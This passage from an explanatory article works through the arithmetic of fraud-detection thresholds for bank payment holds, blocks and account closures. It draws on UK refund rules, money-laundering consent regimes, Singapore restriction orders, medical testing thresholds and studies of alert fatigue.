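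A bank that bears few of the losses makes the opposite mistake and sets its threshold too high. The 15% row roughly matches European credit transfers in 2024. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the bank will choose the right threshold if it bears the same share of both, here 25%. Lawmakers can achieve this by changing who pays for fraud or by making banks compensate customers whose payments they wrongly stop. Penalties for failing to report money laundering lower the threshold because they raise the bank's cost of a missed case.

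Keeping records of alerts can also change the bank's costs. The American lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that logged alerts may shape lawsuits over what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment. If they are right, a flag raises the bank's expected loss from letting the payment through, even if the flag adds little to the probability of fraud. The bank then has a reason to block more of the payments it flags, or to flag fewer payments.

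### The UK's reimbursement rule

Britain has changed who pays for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that banks that had signed a voluntary code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, and other payment firms refunded 17%. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100, and it can refuse customers who were not careful enough, unless they were vulnerable. The rule does not cover international payments or payments to crypto exchanges. Seers wrote for Reuters in June 2026 that no other country required such refunds.

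If the £4,800 payment is a scam, the sending bank now loses about £2,400. If a wrongful block costs the bank £5, the threshold for a bank that used to refund nothing falls from "never block" to a 0.2% chance of a scam. The receiving bank also loses about £2,400, where previously it usually lost nothing. On this arithmetic, a sending bank that already refunded victims in full has slightly less reason to block than before, because the receiving bank now pays half.

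Firms mostly responded as expected from the arithmetic. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate it, using data from 23 firms that handle 95% of payments on Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers. Firms outside the old code described the biggest changes, and several said they had revised their risk appetite because of the refunds they expected to pay. One took several measures, including building a system to hold and release higher-risk payments, and reported losses about 50% below its forecast. Firms that had signed the code mostly refined their existing controls, and the clearest effect on them was on incoming payments. They did not relax their checks on outgoing payments, so the new split of refund costs was not their only consideration. Many firms also cited protecting customers and keeping their trust.

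In the year after the rule began, the monthly value of APP scams sent over Faster Payments was about 21% lower than in April to December 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. But the largest falls were at firms that previously had the highest fraud rates, which suggests the rule was at least part of the cause. Lower thresholds don't explain the whole fall, because firms also improved their detectors, and a better detector stops more fraud at the same threshold.

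UK Finance, the banks' trade association, accepts in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that refunds have improved outcomes for victims but argues that they are not stopping fraud. By its count, APP losses rose 19% in 2025, and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further rise of 22% in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier. UK Finance counts losses when a firm closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts them when the scam happens. Because victims can take 18 months to report an investment scam, many of those in the 2025 figures probably predate the rule. This delay explains less of the increase as time passes. UK Finance also includes types of fraud that the rule does not cover, and Frontier Economics found that international scams had increased, perhaps because criminals moved to payments outside the rule.

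Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole increase in international scams, and if scams that are slow to come to light fell as much as the others, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

None of these figures includes the harm to customers whose legitimate payments firms delayed or stopped, which Frontier Economics could not quantify. It found that friction had increased in some cases, with limited evidence of material wider harm. If each wrongful block does £15 of harm, 1.1 million to 1.9 million extra blocks a year would cancel the net benefit. The example bank alone flags 3.6 million legitimate payments a year. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that liability changes how firms act, but it cannot show whether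 their thresholds are now too low.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence that customers became reckless once someone else paid for their mistakes. In the 18 months to March 2026, firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

### When nobody knows the costs

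An obvious objection is that nobody knows C. A bank can look up what a fraud cost, but not how much a customer values having her rent arrive on time. Some harms, such as being treated as a criminal, may have no sensible price.

Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a wrongful block and the harm of a missed fraud, even if the bank refuses to put a price on either. If an agent blocks £2,000 payments only when fraud is more likely than not, it treats a wrongful block as just as bad as losing £2,000. Because only the ratio matters, the bank doesn't have to price a customer's distress. It can decide how many innocent customers it is willing to block to stop one fraud of a given size, and calculate the threshold from that number.

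The exact ratio may not matter. For the £4,800 payment with an 8.3% chance of fraud, blocking is the better choice unless a wrongful block costs more than £432. People who disagree about whether it costs £5 or £200 can still agree to block. If the chance of fraud is 0.18%, the break-even cost is only £8.64, and the two estimates lead to different decisions. This sensitivity analysis shows the bank which decisions need C to be estimated more precisely. When Correa Bahnsen and colleagues varied the cost of an investigation from €1 to €5, their corrected per-payment thresholds remained the cheapest method, although the saving over the ordinary random forest shrank from 38% to 16%. Vu's low cut-off would fail the same test.

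If past cases record costs, the bank can estimate the costs for each new case just as it estimates probabilities. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) describes Elkan's work with Zadrozny on estimating both. But this doesn't help with harms that nobody recorded.

Under the Neyman-Pearson approach, the bank sets a ceiling on the false-positive rate instead of a price on errors, then catches as many frauds as it can without exceeding the ceiling. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best way to do this is to flag the cases with the highest likelihood ratios, lowering the cut-off until the false-positive rate reaches the ceiling. A ceiling suits harms that people regard as a matter of rights, because no amount of prevented fraud can justify going above it. It is also fairly easy to check, because the bank needs only a sample of innocent payments, which it has plenty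 of, and does not need calibrated probabilities.

A ceiling on the false-positive rate still implies that some number of blocked innocent payments is as bad as one missed fraud, and that number depends on the base rate. In the earlier example, the 1,000 highest-scoring payments contained 500 frauds and 500 innocent payments, and the other 9,890 flagged payments contained 400 frauds. Raising the ceiling from 0.05% to 1% of innocent payments would let the bank block all the flagged payments. It would stop 400 more frauds a day and block 9,490 more innocent payments, or about 24 for each extra fraud. At the base rate for credit transfers, the same change would stop only eight more frauds and block about 1,200 innocent payments for each one. The false-positive rate would be 1% in both cases, so a bank that monitored only that rate would not notice the difference. It should also calculate how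 many innocent payments it blocks for each extra fraud it stops, and lower the ceiling if the number is more than it would accept.

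## How reversibility creates more than one threshold

One threshold is enough only when the agent has two options. If a bank can also pause a payment and investigate before deciding, it needs two thresholds, one for intervening at all and a much higher one for taking drastic action.

Suppose £2,000 arrives in a customer's account and he tells the bank to send it straight on to someone else. He may be repaying a friend, or he may be a money mule, someone who lets criminals move stolen money through his account. If he is a mule, the £2,000 belongs to a scam victim. Clare and Clifford (2026) report in *POCA Advisory Issue 3* that British firms closed 230,000 suspected mule accounts in 2025, up from 185,000 in 2023.

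If the agent releases stolen money, the victim loses £2,000. If it closes an innocent customer's account, the harm is £1,500, because his card stops working, his rent doesn't go out and he may struggle to open an account elsewhere. With only these two options, under the rule from the previous section, the agent should close the account when the probability of fraud is above 1,500 / 3,500 = 42.9%.

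Now let the agent hold the payment while someone checks where the money came from. The hold and the check together cost £5, and the check misses 10% of frauds. If p is the probability of fraud, the expected costs are:

- Release: 2,000p
- Hold and check: 5 + 10% × 2,000p = 5 + 200p
- Close: 1,500(1 − p)

A hold is cheaper than releasing the payment when 5 + 200p < 2,000p, which means p is above 5 / 1,800 = 0.28%. Closing the account is cheaper than a hold when 1,500(1 − p) < 5 + 200p, which means p is above 1,495 / 1,700 = 87.9%.

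| Probability of fraud | Release | Hold and check | Close | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | £4 | £5 | £1,497 | Release |
| 8.3% | £166 | £22 | £1,376 | Hold |
| 60% | £1,200 | £125 | £600 | Hold |
| 95% | £1,900 | £195 | £75 | Close |

When a hold is available, the agent should intervene at a probability about 150 times lower than the old threshold of 42.9%, but close only at about twice that threshold. At 42.9%, releasing and closing each have an expected cost of £857, while a hold costs £91, so the agent no longer switches from one action to another at that point.

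For a loss L, a wrongful closure that costs K, a hold that costs h and a check that misses a share m of frauds, the thresholds are:

hold above h / ((1 − m)L)

close above (K − h) / (K + mL)

### What the two thresholds depend on

This algebra assumes that p is calibrated, that the £5 is the same whether or not the customer is guilty, and that no money leaves during the hold. It also assumes that the agent closes the account if the check finds fraud and releases the payment if it doesn't, and that the check never wrongly identifies an innocent customer as a fraudster. The last assumption is the least realistic, and it matters most for the lower threshold.

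| Change to the example | Hold above | Close above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28% | 87.9% |
| The check misses 50% of frauds | 0.50% | 59.8% |
| The check condemns 1% of innocent customers | 1.1% | 87.8% |
| The hold costs £500 | 27.8% | 58.8% |

If the check wrongly identifies one innocent customer in a hundred as a fraudster, each of them loses £1,500, which adds an average of £15 to the cost of holding an innocent payment. That is three times the cost of the hold itself, and it quadruples the lower threshold. A check that misses more frauds mainly affects the upper threshold, because a clean result is weaker evidence of innocence. If the hold cost more than £771, it would not be the best choice at any probability of fraud.

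More options can create more thresholds. If each option's expected value is a straight line when plotted against the probability, the best option can change only where two lines cross, as Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of AI agents that decide for themselves when to step in. An option whose line is never the highest adds no threshold.

For example, suppose an automated question to the customer costs £1 and catches 30% of frauds. The agent should then ask when the probability of fraud is above 0.17%, hold above 0.33% and close above 87.9%. But if the question catches less than 18% of frauds, asking is never the best option, because whenever fraud is likely enough to justify the £1 question, it is also likely enough to justify a £5 hold, which saves more. The catch rate could easily be that low for scams in which the payer believes the scammer's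 story and confirms the payment.

A simple block would stop this £2,000 payment just as well as closure does, and the previous section put the cost of a wrongful block at £20. If only this payment mattered, the agent should hold it at probabilities between 0.28% and 6.8%, block it above that, and never close the account. Closure is worth its much higher cost only if it prevents later frauds. If a real mule would use the open account to move another £2,000, closing it is better than just blocking the payment when the probability is above 42.5%.

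### Testing and treatment in medicine

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the same pair of thresholds for doctors in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). A doctor who suspects a disease can do nothing, treat the patient, or order a test and act on the result. Below the "testing threshold", the disease is so unlikely that the test isn't worth its cost and risk. Above the "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing. Suppose the harm of treating a healthy patient is £1,500, the benefit of treating a sick one is £2,000, and the test costs £5 and misses 10% of cases. Their formulas then put the testing threshold at 0.28% and the test-treatment threshold at 87.9%.

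Even when the stakes are high and the test is cheap, the agent can skip it if no result would change the treatment. In the bank example, suppose the probability of fraud is 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1. A clean check is ten times as likely for an innocent payment as for a fraudulent one, so it would reduce the odds to 1.9 to 1, a probability of 66%. This is still above 42.9%, the threshold for choosing closure over release, so the agent would close the account anyway.

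A bank should be slow to apply this reasoning to its customers. Suppose an agent always holds and checks before closing an account, and still closes it after a clean check if the probability remains above 42.9%. The extra step costs at most £5 per case and gives every customer a chance to explain before losing the account. It also protects against overconfident models. If the model gives a 95% probability but the true figure is 60%, closing at once costs £475 more on average than holding first.

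Innocent customers would not be rare among those above the upper threshold. If each of the 230,000 suspected mule accounts closed in 2025 had exactly an 87.9% probability of being a mule account, about 28,000 of them would have belonged to innocent people. The real number could be much higher or lower, depending on how strong the evidence was in each case.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974, economists published two more general versions of this argument for irreversible decisions, neither of which depends on a dislike of risk. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that could not be restored. They showed that developing it now can be the wrong choice even if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs, because waiting would let people use information that arrives later. Claude Henry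 similarly found, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, that decision-makers who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

The 60% row of the first table shows the same effect. Closing the account costs £600 on average and releasing the payment costs £1,200, so a bank that compares only those two would close the account. But a hold costs £125, so keeping both options open saves £475 after paying for the hold. This saving peaks at £766 at 42.9% and falls to zero at the two thresholds.

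Waiting has this value only if it produces information that could change the decision. If the bank held the payment for three days without checking anything, it would pay £5 and then face the same choice with the same probability. Tang and colleagues argue that, apart from side effects such as politeness, a question cannot be worth asking if no answer would change what the agent believes, is allowed to do or does next. The US Social Security Administration's three-day hold on telephone claims came close to being a wait that produced no useful information, because the check behind it found almost no fraud.

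### When doing nothing is the irreversible choice

Arrow and Fisher's wilderness stays as it is if nobody acts. But if an agent does nothing about an instant payment, the money leaves within seconds, and a money mule can pass it on soon afterwards. Holding the payment is therefore the equivalent of leaving the wilderness alone.

An agent that is unsure should default to whichever option it can still reverse later. Developers can easily get this wrong by telling it to do nothing. Tang and colleagues treat silence as an option that lets the agent keep watching and step in later. That is reasonable for an agent looking for a pattern in an account over several weeks, but not for one checking a payment that is about to be sent.

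Banks recover some money after it has been sent. Frontier Economics found that receiving banks returned funds worth 16% of the value of scam claims. At that rate, the expected loss from the £2,000 fraud would be £1,680, and the threshold for a hold would rise from 0.28% to 0.33%. If banks recovered half of the money, the threshold would be only 0.56%, so a cheap hold would still be justified at a low probability of fraud.

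Unlike a recovery, a refund moves the loss to the banks rather than removing it. It also leaves some of the harm to the victim, since shame and self-doubt can remain after the money is returned. Frontier Economics estimates that the share of scam losses firms refunded rose from 54% to 65% after refunds became compulsory, but in a survey it cites, 85% of victims described long-term effects.

### Posner's formula for injunctions

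Judges face the same problem when one side asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial. Granting it can do harm that the final judgment won't repair, and so can refusing it. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a distributor of surgical staplers wanted to keep its contract in force while it sued the manufacturer that had cancelled it. Judge Richard Posner, writing for a US federal appeals court, held that a court should grant the injunction if:

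P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, and so that refusing the injunction would be a mistake. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it. The court should therefore grant the injunction when P is above Hd / (Hp + Hd), which is the two-action rule from the previous section. A plaintiff who will probably lose at trial can still deserve an injunction if refusing it would cause much more irreparable harm than granting it.

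Applied to the payment example, Posner's formula separates harm that a later decision can repair from harm that it can't. According to the FCA, a British bank must cover the late fees and interest caused by a hold, but not wider losses, such as those from an investment the customer couldn't make in time. A judge using the formula would leave out the late fees and count the missed investment. An agent that tries to minimise everyone's costs has to count both, since somebody still pays the late fees, but the missed investment deserves more attention because the customer bears the loss.

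Courts also usually require the plaintiff to put up security to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. This gives the plaintiff a reason not to seek an injunction lightly, much as having to compensate customers for wrongful holds would make a bank more careful.

In dissent, Judge Luther Swygert objected to reducing a complex body of law to a simple formula. He was right about precision, since nobody in the case could have measured Hp or Hd exactly, but a judge who weighs these harms without a formula is still comparing them. The objection is even weaker for software, which needs a number anyway.

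### When a hold does lasting harm

The worked example assumes that every hold costs £5. That may be about right for many payments, but Frontier Economics reports particular concern about businesses, whose payments are often large and may be needed for payroll, supplies or property. A consumer group described an immobile scam victim who relied heavily on online banking, so freezing her account would do much more harm than delaying a single payment.

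The bank can lift the hold in all these cases, but it cannot restore the house purchase that fell through or the trust of employees whose wages came late. The same problem arises when a government restores a benefit after suspending it, as in the British child benefit case described later. For decisions like these, h should include the harm that remains after the step has been undone. If a hold on a £2,000 payment does £500 of such harm, the agent should place it only when the probability of fraud is above 27.8%. That is 100 times the threshold for the hold that does £5 of harm, although the bank can lift either hold.

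The harm also tends to grow with time, while each extra day of checking tends to reveal less. Suppose the probability of fraud is 8.3% at the start, and the first day's check finds nothing. The probability falls to 0.9%. Suppose also that each further day costs £5 and uncovers half of the frauds that are still hidden:

- On the second day, the expected saving is 0.9% × 50% × £2,000, or about £9. This is more than £5, so the hold should continue.
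- If that check is clean too, the probability falls to 0.45%. A third day would save about £4.50, so the bank should release the payment.

If the second day of a hold costs £20 because the customer's rent is now late, the bank should release the payment after the first clean check. The bank should therefore make a separate calculation before extending a hold, using the latest probability and the cost of the next day. If it uses only the original 8.3%, it will hold payments for too long.

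A time limit is a crude substitute for this calculation. It will end some holds shortly before the evidence arrives and let others continue needlessly. But it protects customers from a bank that forgets their case or has no reason to hurry because the delay mostly hurts the customer.

### How the law limits holds

Britain has two regimes for holding suspicious payments. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (HM Treasury, 2024) created the payment delays described earlier. The older *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* covers money that may itself be the proceeds of crime. A bank that suspects this asks the National Crime Agency for consent, which gives it a defence against a money-laundering charge. Singapore has gone further and lets the police restrict a person's banking to protect them from a scammer, as set out in *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (Singapore Ministry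 of Home Affairs, 2025).

| | UK payment delay | UK consent regime | Singapore restriction order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The payer's bank | The bank asks and the National Crime Agency answers | A police officer |
| Evidence | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | Suspicion that the money is criminal property | Reasonable belief that the person will pay a scammer |
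| What stops | One payment | The transaction the bank asked about | Transfers, cash machines and credit |
| Time limit | End of the fourth business day after the order | 7 working days for an answer, 31 more days after a refusal, and up to 186 more by court order | 30 days, with up to five extensions of 30 days |
| If nobody acts in time | The bank must pay, unless it has grounds to refuse | The bank may go ahead | The order lapses |

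The mule in the worked example shows why an agent has to know the law as well as the probabilities. A British bank could not use the 2024 power to delay his payment, because he is both the payer and the suspect, so it would have to use the consent regime. Tang and colleagues build such limits into their model by treating permission as a fixed constraint that no expected benefit can outweigh. The agent first rules out the steps it may not take, then chooses the remaining step with the lowest expected loss.

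#### UK payment delays

The 2024 power applies to sterling payments within the United Kingdom that the payer has authorised. It doesn't cover payments initiated by or through the payee, which include most card payments. The FCA thinks the money should stay in the payer's account and keep earning interest during the hold, although the payer can't spend it.

Firms responding to the FCA's consultation asked what to do if the four days ran out and they had the same suspicion but no further evidence. The FCA referred them to the usual conditions for refusing a payment. The hold has then produced no information, so the bank must again choose between release and refusal. A plausible explanation from the customer would have lowered the probability of fraud, but an unanswered call would probably have hardly changed it.

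Respondents also warned that a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by sending the money through another bank. Suppose one in five victims does this after a block. The expected cost of blocking a £2,000 payment is then 20(1 − p) for innocent customers plus 400p for victims who pay anyway, or 20 + 380p. A hold that costs 5 + 200p is cheaper at every probability, even when the bank is certain that the payment is a scam. This assumes that a conversation during the hold stops 90% of victims for good, which may be optimistic. But the comparison shows that a hold can help persuade the customer as well as inform the bank. The FCA confirms that the rules don't prevent a bank from trying to deter the customer from paying by another route.

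No published figures show whether banks use the power well. A Treasury minister was asked in June 2026 how often banks had used it in 2025, and replied that the department does not collect data on it (copy of the written answer in Parallel Parliament, *Payments*, 2026). Frontier Economics asked payment firms about holds but did not receive comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. Eight firms said they had introduced holds or pauses for high-risk payments since April 2023, though not necessarily under the new power. One firm said it held more payments after the refund rule began, but now resolves them faster and stops fewer genuine ones.

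Banks' records of delayed payments could fill part of this gap. If 98% of held payments go through, the average probability of fraud was probably around 2%, apart from any frauds that the checks missed. That would be well above the 0.28% threshold for a hold that does £5 of harm on a £2,000 payment, but below the 27.8% threshold for one that does £500 of harm. The FCA could make this comparison for different types of payment if it collected the records.

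#### The UK consent regime

The consent regime is used often, despite its severity. The National Crime Agency received 57,666 requests for a defence against money laundering in 2024–25, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). It took an average of 2.8 days to decide, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), so most customers waited well under the full seven working days.

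Refusals seem to be rare. Financial Institutions News (2023) put them at just over 2,000 out of about 83,000 requests in 2021–22, or about 2.4%, and noted that the agency later granted many of the refused requests. The other requests were not necessarily false alarms. Consent protects the bank from prosecution for the transaction, but it does not clear the customer, and the agency may let suspicious money move because it can't build a case in time.

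The sums involved can be large enough to justify a lot of waiting. According to CILEx Regulation, the regime denied suspects £382.6 million in 2024–25. That is about £6,600 per request, including those the agency granted. A few big cases probably account for much of the total, and some of the money may turn out to be legitimate. The previous year's figure was £183.5 million, and Clifford Chance (2025) counts 1,785 freezing, forfeiture and restraint orders that followed refused requests.

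The regime requires more justification as the hold gets longer, which fits the earlier point about growing harm. A bank's suspicion is enough for the first few days. After that, the agency has to refuse consent, which starts a 31-day moratorium, according to a Home Office circular. Investigators need a court's approval to extend the moratorium. They made 151 such applications in 2024–25, twice as many as the year before, according to The Paypers. If the agency doesn't respond within seven working days, the bank can go ahead with the transaction. This default puts the burden of acting on the authorities rather than on the customer, who may not know about the request.

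According to the law firm TLT's (2025) summary of the agency's guidance, the bank must also specify a particular future act, such as transferring a known amount on a given date. An agent could not use one request to get permission for whatever the customer does next.

Customers have few remedies while they wait. The Court of Appeal has held that courts should not intervene during the seven-day and 31-day periods, according to the case summary *Money laundering*. An earlier ruling, reported in New Law Journal's *Proceeds of Crime* (2007), gives customers some protection. The authority must not withhold consent without good reason, and it must keep the case under review and give consent once the reason has gone. As in the two-day example above, the hold must be reconsidered as the evidence changes, but the customer is badly placed to enforce this duty.

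#### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's orders are temporary but can do a lot of harm while they last. By default they apply at the country's seven major retail banks, and the person has to ask the police for money to live on. An appeal to the Commissioner of Police does not suspend the order. It therefore makes sense that the police need reasonable belief rather than suspicion, and may use an order only after other attempts to convince the person have failed.

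The police have used the power sparingly. *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) lists 12 orders from 1 July 2025, when the Act took effect, to 15 February 2026. Nine were still in force. The police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, and two had ended because they reached the limit of five extensions. Those two orders must have lasted about six months, so they must have started within the Act's first seven weeks.

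This is quite different from the £5 hold with a quick check. When the police issue an order, they already believe that a scam is under way and need time to persuade the victim, often with help from relatives. Of the three orders that ended, two expired. That is too few to judge the scheme by, and the ministry doesn't say whether those two people went on to pay the scammer. But it suggests that persuasion can take much longer than checking a payment, which makes the cost of the hold matter more.

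The ministry could reduce that burden. Ten of the 12 people under orders applied to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police approved all ten. An order that allowed a fixed weekly amount from the start would have spared them the application and probably let very little money reach a scammer. A member of parliament proposed similar measures, such as transaction limits or continued bill payments. The minister answered that banks would need significant system changes, which the government had decided not to prioritise. With 12 orders in seven and a half months, the changes may not be worth the money. If the police start to issue hundreds, a less restrictive hold would be worth building, and it would also justify using the orders at a lower probability of harm.

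## How analyst capacity and fatigue change the threshold

In the money-mule example, the check during a hold missed 10% of frauds no matter how many payments the bank sent to it. Review by human analysts is a second detector behind the first, but its error rates depend on how many cases the first one passes on.

Suppose the software sends analysts 200 alerts a day, 40 of them real, and they recognise 90% of the real ones. The bank then lowers the score cut-off to catch more fraud. The analysts now get 1,000 alerts a day, 60 of them real, but they have a fifth of the time for each and recognise only half of the real ones.

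| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 200 | 1,000 |
| Real cases among them | 40 (20%) | 60 (6%) |
| Share of real cases that analysts recognise | 90% | 50% |
| Frauds caught | 36 | 30 |
| Innocent customers wrongly refused | 5 | 28 |

The software's recall has gone up by half, yet the bank catches fewer frauds. Analysts would need to recognise at least 60% of the real cases for the bank to catch as many as before. The last row assumes that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the innocent cases they review, a rate taken from *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system.

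### What a place in the queue costs

Limited time raises the cut-off even if analysts never tire. In the mule example, a hold and check cost £5 and prevented 90% of a £2,000 loss, so it was worthwhile above a 0.28% probability of fraud. If thousands of payments a day are above that mark but the team can check only 400, it should check the 400 most likely to be fraudulent. If the last of these has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, checking it saves £180 on average, or £175 after the £5 cost of the check.

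A payment that takes another's place in the queue has to save at least as much as the one it displaces. This adds £175 to the cost of a check, bringing it to £180, so the threshold for a hold is 180 / 1,800 = 10%. Economists call the extra £175 a shadow price. It falls to zero on a quiet day and rises with the backlog, so the threshold should move with the queue. An agent that escalates a case to a person should include this price too.

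The shadow price also shows when to hire. A 10% cut-off makes the best use of 400 checks, but if one more check a day saves £175 beyond its own cost, the bank has too few analysts.

Overload has a worse effect at the high end of the scale, where it lowers the threshold for closing an account without a check. When a check costs £180 instead of £5, that threshold drops from 87.9% to 77.6%. By this calculation, an overloaded bank should close more accounts without examining them, which is a good reason to fix the overload instead.

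Fatigue adds a cost that falls on the other alerts in the queue. Suppose detection declines steadily from 90% at 200 alerts to 50% at 1,000, or 0.05 percentage points per alert. With 40 real cases in the queue, one more alert loses 40 × 0.0005 = 0.02 catches among them. The new alert has a 90% chance of being recognised if it is real, so it is worth sending only if its probability is above 0.02 / 0.9 = 2.2%. In general, an alert adds to the total caught only if:

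p > Rs / d

R is the number of real cases already in the queue, d is the detection rate, and s is the fall in that rate per extra alert. At 1,000 alerts, the minimum probability has risen to 6%, but the 800 extra alerts had an average probability of only 2.5%. If each had exactly that chance, the number of frauds caught would peak at just over 36, at about 300 alerts, and then decline.

What happens to alerts that nobody opens also matters. In Brazil, a bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in PixSim the payment goes through if no analyst has decided by then. Under one fixed rule, 2% of alerts expired when Zeimarani and colleagues matched staffing to the daily pattern of payments, and 52% expired when they spread the same hours evenly over the day. A bank with a backlog should check its staffing schedule before changing the threshold.

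Zeimarani and colleagues also compared a rule with fixed cut-offs against one that raises its alert cut-off as the queue grows. With six analysts the fixed rule lost less money to fraud, but with three its advantage disappeared. The fixed rule also blocked the highest-scoring payments without review, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the cut-off. The review times and accuracy rates are also assumptions, and the simulator's documentation lists "no public source" for the time an analyst spends on a case.

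### When staffing set the cut-off at U.S. Bank

From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank capped the number of money-laundering alerts it reviewed on the basis of staffing and resources, as its parent company accepted in an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned in December 2009 that staff were "stretched dangerously thin".

The bank knew roughly what it was missing, because it investigated a limited number of transactions outside the caps. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, these tests regularly found that more than 25% should have led to a suspicious activity report. Corporate Compliance Insights gives a range of 25% to 80%. By comparison, 2% to 10% of ordinary alerts end in a report, according to the paper on Swift's website. The tested transactions may have been the most suspicious of those outside the caps, and a report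 doesn't prove a crime. Even so, the bank was ignoring transactions that were more likely to warrant a report than the alerts analysts at many banks investigate.

FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, concluded that U.S. Bank had wilfully broken the law. Its director said the bank had capped alerts instead of increasing capacity. FinCEN also said a banking regulator had warned the bank several times that caps based on staff size could lead to enforcement. The bank eventually paid $613 million in total. American banks therefore can't count on a shortage of analysts to excuse a high cut-off.

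### How accurate reviewers are

The U.S. Bank case shows what people miss when they never see an alert, but not what they miss when they see too many. Direct experiments on fraud analysts are scarce and small. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) tested three analysts, who differed widely in how long they took to decide but showed no significant difference in the quality of their decisions. A sample this small can reveal only large differences, and the experiment compared ways of explaining a model's output rather than workloads.

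The nearest parallel is the security operations centre (SOC), where staff review alarms about possible computer intrusions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees real alarms from their own centre. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but could seldom justify their decisions correctly.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an AI assistant for the same kind of work in a small user study. Without help, participants classified 65.4% of alerts correctly, and none of them recognised the false alarms. Accuracy was 86.5% with one version of the assistant but only 65.4% with another. The paper attributes the lower result partly to everyone having used that version last. Fatigue could be the reason, but the study design can't separate its effect from that of the change of version.

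Most of the evidence on the effect of alert volume comes from analysts' own accounts. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. Twelve of the 20 survey respondents found the number of alerts overwhelming, and four disagreed. One lead analyst said that 99% of the alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

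Most of these were what another interviewee called benign triggers, where the rule works as designed but the activity is legitimate. One centre's customer sells furniture that includes a "drop table". Those words are also a command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale sets off an alarm. The deposit for a new kitchen is the same kind of alert. A bank can remove many of these alerts by giving the software more context, such as a recent quote from a kitchen firm, and this loses less recall than raising the cut-off would. But the exceptions need regular review. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how they accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

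Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through their institution's contacts, mostly in Britain, and did not measure anyone's accuracy. Their interviews are good evidence that false alarms are a burden, but they can't be used to estimate the detection rates in the opening table.

### Repeated alerts in medicine

Medicine has much larger studies, because hospital software logs how doctors respond to each warning. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 clinicians in and around New York who received about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to give a flu vaccine, and 326,000 drug warnings over three and a half years.

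Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, so two extra reminders would roughly halve acceptance. Each five-point rise in the share of repeats (the same reminder about the same patient in the same year) was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no general decline over time, although a decline would be expected if clinicians simply got used to them.

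This is partly evidence against the opening example, in which more work alone makes people worse. But Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' averages, which would hide the effect of one very busy day. They also measured how often clinicians accepted reminders, not whether those decisions were correct. Repeated reminders are often useless, and ignoring a useless reminder is the right decision, so some of the apparent fatigue may be good judgment.

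The finding about repeated reminders probably transfers best to bank analysts. Once clinicians had overridden a reminder, they overrode it 88% of the times it reappeared. An analyst who cleared an alert on a customer last month may well clear it again without noticing that something has changed. The bank should merge repeated alerts into one case and show the analyst only what is new.

More recent reviews agree that alerts are a burden but add little about its size. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* counted 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects, including ignored alarms. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that nurses in British hospitals who got more than 20 alerts a shift rated their own vigilance lower than did nurses who got fewer than 10.

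### Rare targets

A lower cut-off also makes real cases rarer in the queue (6% instead of 20% in the opening example), and people are bad at finding rare things. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites several experiments, including those of Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, in which untrained observers could miss 40% or more of targets that appeared in 10% of trials or fewer.

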